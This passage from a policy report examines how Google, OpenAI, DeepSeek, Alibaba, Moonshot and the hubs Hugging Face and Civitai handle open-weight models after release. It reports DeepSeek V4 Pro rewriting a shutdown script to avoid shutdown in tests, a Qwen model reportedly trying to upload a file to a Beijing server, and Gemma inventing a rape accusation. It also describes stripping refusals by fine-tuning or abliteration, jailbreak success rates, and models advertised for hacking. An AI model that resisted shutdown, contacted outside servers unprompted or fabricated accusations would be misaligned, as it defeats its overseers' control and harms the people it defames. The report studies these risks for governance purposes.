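PAI may have influenced Meta in ways that left no public trace, for example through Rudolph's or Pineau's conversations with colleagues. Better evidence of influence would be a practice that PAI had asked for, that Meta adopted after October 2023, and that brought Meta no obvious commercial benefit. Examples would be published criteria for withdrawing a model or regular figures on violations of the Llama policy. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is weaker evidence. PAI does want developers to give later users safety tools, but Meta would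 have had only two months to read the guidance and build the model, and safer applications also make Llama easier to adopt.

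## Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss

Google and OpenAI also had staff in the working group for PAI's 2023 guidance. Both sell access to their strongest models and give away smaller ones. Google has released Gemma models since 2024 alongside its closed Gemini models, and OpenAI released two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. A weaker model should leave its developer with less to worry about after release, and OpenAI ran unusually demanding tests of that assumption before it published the weights.

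### Gemma's terms before and after April 2026

Google wrote its own terms for Gemma models older than Gemma 4. The *Gemma Terms of Use* still apply to those models, and anyone who uses one accepts the terms, wherever they got the file. Users must also avoid a list of prohibited uses. In a February 2024 copy of the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, these include content that violates other people's rights and dangerous, illegal or malicious activities, such as the sexual exploitation of children.

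Google gave fine-tuners firmer duties than PAI did. Anyone who publishes a modified Gemma must include the same restrictions in their own licence, pass on Google's terms and mark the files they changed. The terms also cover new models trained on Gemma's output to perform like Gemma. In principle, the restrictions still apply however many people alter the model.

Google also claims the right to restrict "remotely or otherwise" any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. It can refuse a customer's requests on its own servers, but it is hard to see how it could restrict use on someone's laptop. Google can also end its agreement with a user, who must then delete every copy, but it could not check that the user had done so, just as Meta could not with ChatBIT.

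Google's right to update the list of prohibited uses is probably more useful. Runway granted irrevocable rights to Stable Diffusion 1.5, but Google could respond to an incident by adding the newly discovered misuse to the list for the older Gemma models.

Google gave up this option for Gemma 4, which it released on 2 April 2026 under Apache 2.0, a licence that grants irrevocable rights and does not restrict use. According to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), a standard licence gives developers clarity and means they don't have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Google may also have worried about losing users to less restricted models, since OpenAI had chosen Apache 2.0 eight months earlier. Meta did the same with Muse Glimmer that August, so three companies that helped to write PAI's guidance have now released language models without the use-restricted licence it asks for.

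### The removal from AI Studio

At a US Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn told a Google vice president that Gemma had invented an accusation of child rape against a conservative activist. In a letter to Google the next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote that when Gemma was asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, it made up an accusation, attached it to an election campaign in the wrong year and supplied links to news articles that do not exist. She gave Google a week to explain these answers and list the steps it would take to remove the false material. She also wrote that Google should shut Gemma down until it could control the model.

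On 31 October Google announced that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, the company said that AI Studio was a tool for developers and that other people had been asking Gemma factual questions there, which Google had never intended. Gemma remained available through Google's API, and the weights stayed public.

Removing Gemma from AI Studio was a smaller step than those PAI describes for open models, which are to stop hosting the model or change its licence. Google still offered another way to use its hosted version. This suited the fault fairly well, because someone who types a question into a web page is more likely to believe the answer than a developer who is testing software. But Google said the removal was meant to prevent confusion, and it did not tell VentureBeat whether developers would keep the projects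 they had built on Gemma in AI Studio.

Google later replied to Blackburn that all language models make things up and that the removal reduced the risk enough, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She objected that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications, so the model "has not been contained". She was right, but because the weights were already in those applications, Google could not have met her demand to shut Gemma down. It could still warn application builders, and its posts on X did say that Gemma was not meant for factual questions, though a builder who missed the news might never have seen them.

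Blackburn also pointed out that Gemini did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and concluded that Google had chosen to release Gemma without safeguards it already knew how to build. This argument is only partly convincing, because a company can add filters and search tools to a hosted model that are not included with downloaded weights, and small models make more mistakes about people anyway. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a test on publicly available facts about people, without web access. The larger gpt-oss model answered falsely 49% of the time and the smaller one 53%, compared with 36% for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Google could perhaps have trained Gemma to decline questions about crimes by named people, which would have reduced the problem without ending it.

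Castro (2025), in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI*, agreed that the accusation was false and that anyone would be angry about it, but stressed that it came from Gemma and not from Google's main consumer product. That distinction matters much less to the person Gemma accused, who has no say in which model an application uses, than to a company choosing a model. Blackburn also claimed that Google's models are biased against conservatives, but her letter does not include the comparison with answers about other politicians needed to support that claim.

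Google acted within a day of the letter, far faster than Runway did over Stable Diffusion 1.5. But Google had faced a senator at a public hearing, which Runway had not, and a private citizen with the same complaint might have waited much longer for Google to act. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, recorded the case in its public monitor, one of the shared incident records that PAI wants companies to support. The entry, *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025), is based on press coverage.

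Gemma returned to AI Studio five months later, when Google offered two of the new models there. Google's release announcement, *Gemma 4*, promoted the models' reasoning and coding but did not discuss whether they were less likely to invent accusations.

### What OpenAI's licence leaves enforceable

OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a separate, two-sentence *USAGE POLICY*. In the first sentence, OpenAI says it hopes people will use its tools safely, and the second commits users "to comply with all applicable law". Hugging Face called the policy "minimal" when it welcomed the models to its site.

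The promise adds little to the law. Fraud committed with gpt-oss is already a crime, so the policy at most lets OpenAI sue for breach as well. The policy also does not cover harmful uses that are legal, such as a propaganda campaign in a country that permits it.

It is also doubtful whether the policy binds people who get the model second-hand. Apache 2.0 requires anyone who passes on a copy to include the licence, but not a separate policy. A Hugging Face user removed the policy file from a repository in an edit titled *Delete USAGE_POLICY*, and people who download the model from there may never learn that a policy existed. Google's older terms, by contrast, required anyone who passed on the model to pass on its restrictions too.

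That leaves enforcement to the authorities and to the companies that host or use the model, which is roughly where PAI's guidance places it. OpenAI has no gpt-oss accounts to close because, according to one of its help articles, it does not serve the models through its API or in ChatGPT. People run them on their own machines or through other companies.

### A test of the worst case

Developers of open models often report how frequently a model refuses harmful requests. This measures the released version, which an attacker can alter. A team at OpenAI therefore made harmful versions of gpt-oss-120b before its release, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

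The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and millions of dollars for computing, who could alter an existing model but not train an equally good one from scratch. It used OpenAI's own training methods, which are probably better than those of most attackers. Further training nearly eliminated the model's refusals of unsafe requests without making it less capable. The team then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

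OpenAI compared the results with two standards. The first was o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a High model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was the open-weight models people could already download, represented by three Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the altered model scored about as well as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek's model.

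The extra training barely improved the model's hacking ability. The altered model still performed worse than o3, and neither could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most of the altered model's failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

The study also found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, even though OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. This suggests that reducing the training data on a subject is no substitute for removing the dangerous part. The result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous documents altogether.

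Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but did not significantly advance them. They gave this marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because of "the lack of meaningful post-release interventions". If anything, their comparison was biased against gpt-oss, since they did not alter the Chinese models in the same way.

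The conclusion depended on timing, though. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the work, and OpenAI relied on them to show that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. Like Tse and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues recognise that small increases can add up over successive releases, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

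### The outside review and the release

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent requests. In response to one, OpenAI strengthened the simulated attack by training the model on laboratory procedures with deliberate errors, the kind of task the model had done worst on.

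The review was limited. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI asked METR to delete a reference to a confidential draft, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

A more serious limit is that OpenAI would not reveal its internal thresholds for the High level in biology or the reasoning behind them, though it told METR that it had set them in advance. Outsiders can therefore see that the altered model was generally weaker than o3, but not how close either model came to High.

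OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High capability level in biology or hacking. The company then released the weights, acknowledging in the model card that it could not add safeguards or revoke access afterwards.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss thoroughly by PAI's standards. The company tried to undo its own safeguards, as PAI asks, and also measured what the model could do without them.

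### What application builders have to add

Many of the safeguards that protect users of OpenAI's own products are not in the weights, so OpenAI says in the model card that companies may need to add their own to match the protections of its API. For example, in a test where a user tried to make the model break a rule set by the application builder, the larger gpt-oss model resisted 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI also left the models' written reasoning unrestricted so that others could monitor it for misbehaviour, and it warns builders to filter that text before users see it.

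In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss that classifies messages according to a safety policy written by the application builder (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). For example, a company with a medical AI assistant could write a rule about drug doses and revise it after a complaint without training a new filter. The model also outputs its reasoning, so staff can check why it flagged a message.

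According to TechInformed, OpenAI cautioned that filters trained on many labelled examples can still outperform the tool on some complex risks, and that the tool may be too slow and need too much computing power to check every message. Small companies may also lack the expertise to write a good policy. OpenAI partly addressed this with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which offers ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. Like Meta's Llama Guard, the tool helps only those who choose to install it.

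### The five duties after release

Gemma 4 and gpt-oss can operate other software, so even these small models might count as Frontier on a strict reading of PAI's criteria. The table treats them as Advanced and shows what the companies' documents provide for each of the five duties.

| Duty | Gemma | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Google logs paying API customers' requests for a limited time to detect violations | OpenAI does not run the models for customers, so it has no requests to log |
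| Incident reporting channels | No address in the terms of use | No address in the usage policy |
| Enforcement | Google can end the rights of violators, but only for models before Gemma 4 | A promise to obey the law |
| Decommissioning and incident response | Google removed Gemma from one site but kept the API and the weights | OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot revoke access |
| Transparency reporting | Totals for downloads and variants | Detailed test results from before the release |

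The logging rule is in Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* and does not apply to downloaded copies. By April 2026, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. These totals indicate how widely the models have spread but do not measure how often people misuse them.

Meta lists its reporting channels in the Llama use policy, where anyone who reads the rules will find them, but Google's terms and OpenAI's policy list none. Both companies may still accept reports, since Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers generally offer a feedback form, an email address or a community forum.

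### Whether testing can replace a response

OpenAI's focus on the period before release makes sense because a developer has little power over weights that other people hold. A reporting channel would not stop a terrorist who ran gpt-oss on a private server. Testing before release offers some protection even if nobody finds the terrorist, provided it shows that a skilled attacker with millions of dollars could not make the model useful for developing weapons. A company with stronger closed models is also well placed to run such a test. OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with o3, and it withheld the weights of ChatGPT Agent, which it was already treating as High in biology.

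But the test covered only biology and hacking, so it would not have caught a false accusation like the one against Blackburn. OpenAI measured false answers about people separately and released the models knowing that they gave such answers about half the time. That was a defensible choice for models that builders can connect to a search tool, but a person whom gpt-oss falsely accuses still needs someone to complain to.

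The result can also become outdated even though the weights stay the same. OpenAI notes in the model card that its scores are probably lower bounds, because better software around the model could raise them. The model failed at hacking mostly because it planned poorly and used tools clumsily, and later software might correct some of those faults. Fine-tuning by others could also change the result. METR points out that the study didn't consider a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights, which an attacker could use without paying for the training.

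People outside OpenAI also cannot fully check the forecast, because the thresholds are secret. Reports of real incidents are one of the few ways to find out if it was wrong. Pratt and Tanjaya argue more broadly that test scores do not directly correspond to safety once a model is part of a complicated social system.

Testing is therefore a reasonable substitute for the power to recall a model, which developers of open-weight models do not have. It cannot replace easier duties, such as publishing an address for complaints and passing serious ones on to hubs and application builders. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard nearly three months after the original models, which shows that a developer can still help builders after releasing the weights.

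A developer could also repeat its worst-case test every year on the old weights, using the latest tools and the most capable derivatives. If the model then crossed the threshold, the developer could warn governments and ask hubs to stop offering the files. It would also have a reason to hold back its next model.

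## DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the e-commerce group that develops the Qwen models, are two of Moonshot's main rivals. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese laboratories started by building on Meta's Llama. In PAI's terms they were then fine-tuners, but they now train the models that others adapt. Their releases also affect what American companies consider safe to publish, since OpenAI partly justified releasing gpt-oss by comparing it with Chinese models that people could already download.

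Partnership on AI (PAI) does not list DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI as partners in its 2025 review. It has admitted Chinese companies before, beginning with the search company Baidu, but none of the five new partners it announced as its tenth anniversary approached is a Chinese developer.

There is also no sign that the three companies use PAI's guidance. DeepSeek published a safety policy on 3 December 2026, and press reports about it do not mention PAI. The policy refers to red lines from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Where the companies do what PAI recommends, they probably decided to do so independently.

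### Licences without use restrictions

DeepSeek once used the kind of licence that PAI recommends. ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Open Source License*, an automated summary, lists several forbidden uses, including harming minors and automating decisions that affect someone's legal rights. Anyone who passed on the model or a derivative had to bind their own users to the same restrictions. DeepSeek also claimed the power to cut off violators remotely, as Google did with its older Gemma models.

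DeepSeek now releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence. ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License* (2026) lists permission to use, modify and distribute DeepSeek-R1, the company's January 2025 reasoning model, including commercially. The main condition is keeping the copyright and licence notices. Alibaba chose the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 that year under a modified MIT licence, which adds only that very large commercial products must display the model's name.

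PAI lists two responses for a developer that wants to decommission an open model. One is to change the licence to limit or forbid further use, and a permissive licence removes that option. DeepSeek could set stricter terms for its next model, but people who already have R1 could keep using it under the old ones. DeepSeek also has no contractual claim against someone who uses R1 in harmful but legal ways.

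PAI suggests that hubs interpret licences consistently when they review complaints. But a version of R1 made for harassing people would not breach DeepSeek's licence, so a hub would have to rely on its own terms of service to act against it. DeepSeek itself can still stop hosting a model, warn users or publish a corrected version.

### After the weights are public

The three companies have published little about the five post-release duties. In 2025, the pages for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 gave general email addresses for questions, whereas PAI asks for a secure channel for safety incidents. None of the three is known to publish a plan for monitoring downloaded models, criteria for withdrawing them or regular figures on misuse. Their permissive licences also leave them few terms to enforce outside their own services.

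Several reports about Qwen in October 2026 gave Alibaba reason to respond. The Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, Cohere's Nick Frosst said Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", though the result was rare. Cohere competes with Alibaba, and a rare result is hard for others to check. But PAI wants a secure channel for reports like this, because a company running the model on confidential files would need a quick answer.

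That month, two companies that publish modified versions of Qwen also reported faults in the originals. Interpretic AI tested how much Qwen3.8-27B withholds when asked in Chinese about politics. Hirundo found that the security of Qwen3-Coder's code varied with the client named in the developer's instructions. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), by the anoni.net community, found no response from the Qwen team and no independent replication as of 1 November. That was only a day after Interpretic AI released its modified model and eleven days after Hirundo published its results, so the lack of a response proves little about Alibaba.

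Both companies offered modified models without waiting for Alibaba, which they could not have done with a closed model. PAI mostly overlooks this advantage of open weights in its division of duties, since it gives fine-tuners no primary duty after release. However, a business that had already installed Qwen3-Coder would benefit only if it heard about the problem and trusted Hirundo's replacement.

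Moonshot AI and Alibaba have recently taken more visible precautions before release, or at least steps with the same effect. In October, Moonshot AI said it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company was still planning to publish the weights when AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported this. The reduction may not last, because hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, and fine-tuning could restore some of the lost ability.

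*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba kept the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed in November, although it had released those of earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba can therefore monitor, correct or withdraw the model. It also charges $1.50 per million input tokens, and that revenue would be a sufficient reason to keep the model closed. A few weeks after the launch, Alibaba released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

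### A test with and without guardrails

The best recent evidence on a Chinese model's safeguards comes from Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the study for a fee agreed in advance, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI compared the model with an earlier version of V4 Pro, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. Concordia AI also works with GLM-5.3's developer, the Chinese company Z.AI.

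Concordia AI tested V4 Pro's abilities in hacking, biology, chemistry and manipulation, and its potential to escape human control. It ran the tests through an API, with and without guardrails (safety filters that run outside the model). It also attacked the model with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards), adapting them as it went.

V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help someone find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. Adaptive jailbreaks lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

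In one set of tests, V4 Pro could avoid being shut down by rewriting the shutdown script. It did so in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about this result because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. A model that thinks a shutdown is a test might behave differently when the shutdown is real.

People who download the weights do not get DeepSeek's guardrails, so the difference between the two sets of results roughly measures how much safety work application builders take on when a developer publishes its weights. PAI makes these builders responsible for adding safeguards suited to their product. A company that installed V4 Pro without such safeguards would offer its customers a noticeably less safe system than DeepSeek's own.

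Even the results without guardrails probably understate what a skilled attacker could do. Concordia AI prompted V4 Pro but did not retrain it, whereas OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to remove its refusals before testing it. Similar fine-tuning would probably remove V4 Pro's refusals too.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found weak safeguards when it tested three older DeepSeek models using downloaded weights. When prompted with publicly known jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models complied with 95 to 100% of harmful requests, compared with 5 to 12% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The American models included the open-weight gpt-oss, so open weights alone do not explain the gap.

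NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes the centre's work as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI therefore had a reason to find fault with DeepSeek, while DeepSeek was Concordia AI's client. Because their interests differed, their agreement that the models' built-in safeguards are weak is more convincing than either result alone. Concordia AI found V4 Pro 0813 substantially safer than its predecessor, though.

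### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

DeepSeek published its policy a week after Concordia AI's report. It is unlikely to have written the whole policy in that week, and it had commissioned the report, so both were probably part of one plan. The policy addresses the report's main finding. DeepSeek will test without guardrails every model it wants to release openly, and will approve the release of weights separately from the launch of an online service.

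DeepSeek sorts each candidate model into one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
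| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Documented evidence of a safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

These rules are more definite than PAI's advice on Frontier models, which does not specify who should make the judgement. DeepSeek assigns it to a committee that is not independent. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee has at least seven members from departments such as management, security, legal and product, and may invite outside experts when necessary. The policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins.

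A model's tier also depends on what competitors release. If Moonshot AI released a stronger model, a DeepSeek model that had counted as L2 could become L1 and no longer need the committee's approval. This follows the logic of marginal risk and has the weakness that Tse and colleagues identified, since each release can raise the baseline against which the next developer measures its model.

V4 Pro 0813 would probably have been an L1 model, because Concordia AI found it behind the best open-weight models in every area. It would have needed only the standard assessment, even though its poor resistance to jailbreaks could make it easier to misuse than more capable models.

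The policy seems to add few responsibilities after release. If DeepSeek finds a risk unacceptable, it can postpone the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It can do these things only before it publishes the weights. The site describes the policy as covering a model's whole life cycle, so the policy may include later duties, but press coverage mentions no channel for reporting incidents or plan for withdrawal. DeepSeek will state in future model cards which risks it evaluated and why it published the model. PAI's transparency reports, by contrast, would cover how people use a model after release.

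### What Chinese frameworks ask

The main Chinese guidance comes from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's most influential AI standards body. In September 2025 it published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, partly in response to the worldwide spread of open-source models. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, small open models had made AI easier for many more people to use since the first version. The framework makes technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains, but is not legally binding.

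TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced it a year later. It has four sets of safety guidelines, for developing models, building and deploying applications, running applications, and using them. The first set matches PAI's category of developers, and the next two largely match its category of application builders. The fourth is for users, to whom PAI assigns no measures.

The arrangement works less well for open weights than for a service whose operator can monitor it and shut it down. Hubs and fine-tuners have no guidelines of their own, although a fine-tuner could reasonably follow the guidelines for developing models. PAI is clearer about who should respond when someone uploads a harmful derivative to a hub. TC260 covers agents better than PAI does, since version 3.0 has an appendix on managing their risks.

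China also has a more detailed national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services, so it is relevant to DeepSeek's chatbot but of little help with a copy of the weights on someone's own computer. Foreign law may require more of these companies, as the EU's rules on general-purpose models do.

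Voluntary commitments also emphasize the period before release. Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, and the following month the Carnegie Endowment hoped that more of them would also join the Seoul commitments, which AI companies from several countries had made in May 2024. Companies that sign the Seoul commitments agree to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to hold back models that would cross them. DeepSeek's policy follows the same general approach, but a release threshold does not determine who should respond to a complaint about a model a year after its release.

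The Chinese government could still impose stricter rules. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts warned in July 2026 that a change might be imminent as Chinese models approached the best closed ones. That month, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source while keeping AI secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance these goals. If it chose control, the simplest rule would be to stop companies from publishing their strongest weights, but this would not affect the copies of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models that people around the world already have.

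## Hugging Face, Civitai and the people who fine-tune models

People download DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models from hubs, which also host versions that others have altered. If someone alters a model to do harm and uploads it, the hub can take it down, but the original developer usually cannot. PAI therefore made hubs primary actors for four of the five post-release duties, though it gave none to the fine-tuners who alter the models.

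### The hubs' rules

Hugging Face has broad rules. By late 2024, its content policy prohibited content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented", as Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand*. Taken literally, this covers even a harmless model of a celebrity. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the policy also forbids models designed to disrupt or break into computer systems, or to write malicious code.

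Until May 2025, Civitai applied its ban on "mature or suggestive" portrayals of real people only to the pictures on its site, not to what a model could produce. Someone could therefore upload a model of an actress and describe it as good at nudity, as long as the sample images were modest. Civitai now bans all models of real people.

Both hubs accept complaints, as PAI asks in its moderation measure. Users can ask Hugging Face to take down a model, and people can ask Civitai to remove their likeness. Civitai also does a little of the pre-hosting review that PAI makes optional. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child abuse images, and removing about five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed to produce realistic images of children, so this screening may well have worked, at least for models that openly stated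 their purpose.

Those figures resemble the transparency reports PAI wants from hubs, but they rely on Civitai's own account. Thorn's *Three-Month Report Card* (2024), which assessed Civitai against nine child-safety commitments, also relies on that account. It found that Civitai had no gaps on one commitment, had made some progress on four and had not started on two. The other two did not apply.

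Hugging Face also has gated access, which requires people to accept an uploader's conditions before downloading a model. PAI suggests something similar for use-restricted licences. A gate can help a careful developer keep track of who has a model. But the uploader decides how strict the gate is, and some uploaders have gated models whose safeguards they removed themselves.

### A count of deepfake models

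Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute studied how many models of identifiable people were available on the two hubs. Hawkins also worked at Google DeepMind during the study. For ethical reasons, the team made no images and instead analysed the models' names, tags, descriptions and download counts.

The team first collected every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. About 80% were LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), small add-on files that teach an image generator a new subject without changing its original weights. Some uploaders said they used as few as 20 photographs, and according to one tutorial, training takes 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than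 10,000 followers on Instagram.

In the second part, the team compared the hubs. It searched each hub for versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight image generator, and left out those with few downloads. It then went through the remaining 15,349 by hand and labelled a model as a deepfake model if its name or description pointed to a real person.

| Hub | Models examined | Deepfake models | Share |
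|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 5,158 | 197 | 3.8% |
| Civitai | 10,191 | 1,884 | 18.5% |

The difference between the hubs is probably smaller than the table suggests, because Hawkins and colleagues counted only LoRAs on Civitai, and people who want to imitate one person usually make a LoRA. Still, Civitai clearly had far more of these models. Hugging Face had the stricter rule, but none of the model descriptions the team examined there mentioned consent, so nearly all 197 models probably broke it. The team suspected that Hugging Face usually acted only after complaints.

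The study provides less evidence about how people used the models. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the Civitai celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Those figures may be too low, because uploaders who wanted to keep their models on the site had good reason to avoid explicit tags. Still, some people surely wanted only non-sexual pictures of celebrities. The team also could not see models that people made at home and never uploaded.

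A small group did much of the uploading. Only 2,804 accounts had posted celebrity models, and one had posted 975. Banning the busiest accounts would therefore have been an easy first step. Uploaders had received only about $1,500 in tips in total, so few can have been doing it for the money.

### Civitai's ban on real people

Civitai itself needed money, which made it vulnerable to pressure from payment companies. In spring 2025, that pressure led it to ban several kinds of sexual content, stop uploaders from earning money on content depicting real people and make that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Limiting search visibility is one of the sanctions PAI recommends, but it was not enough for the payment companies. LA Weekly reported that Civitai's card processor stopped serving the site on 23 May because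 the processor was uncomfortable with explicit AI-generated content.

The day before, Civitai had announced in a *Policy Update* (2025) that it was removing every model and image based on a real person, whether a private individual or a public figure, even if the content was innocent. Its example was fan art of Indiana Jones that looks like Harrison Ford. The company mentioned new laws in the United States and Europe, but also said that the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and that it had to finish within the week.

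Civitai did not say in the announcement how many models it would remove. The total was probably more than 30,000. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found 33,804 models of real people among the 221,304 files it surveyed on the site, a number close to the Oxford count. 404 Media predicted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that the ban would significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual AI pornography, at least for a while.

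Payment companies, which PAI left off its map, got Civitai to act within weeks, which researchers and journalists had not managed to do. But they are a crude substitute for moderation. Civitai's processor objected to explicit content, not to the lack of consent, and Civitai responded with a ban that also covered a good deal of harmless fan art. A hub that doesn't rely on card payments for such material would not face similar pressure.

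Civitai's users anticipated the ban. Earlier in May they began organising on the chat service Discord to save the models, and they later uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. If Civitai removed a little over 30,000, about one in six reappeared on Hugging Face. Civitai had also let the original uploaders keep access to their models for a short time. The sudden removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed that people with legitimate projects need notice, but notice also gives others time to copy the models.

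Hugging Face's policy already prohibited these models, so the company needed no new rule to remove them. Many were probably exact copies, which Hugging Face could have detected automatically with a list of fingerprints from Civitai.

404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that another hub, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models in July 2025, also because of payment companies. People who make such models were running out of easy places to put them, so Hugging Face's enforcement mattered more.

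### Models without safeguards on Hugging Face

Uncensored models are a problem as well as sexual images. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", according to Stokel-Walker. Abliteration means finding and removing the small part of a model's internal workings that makes it refuse requests.

Hugging Face's rules do not clearly forbid such models, because a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for crime. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. But the same uploader still offered a similar version with gated access, and other people's models openly advertised for hacking stayed up. The makers of one said they had tested it by having it write ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not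 the others.

Hugging Face may have removed that model because someone complained or because its name was too blatant to ignore. If the name was the problem, an uploader could satisfy Hugging Face by choosing a less explicit one. PAI says a hub's terms should make clear which uses are acceptable, but uploaders could hardly tell that from this removal.

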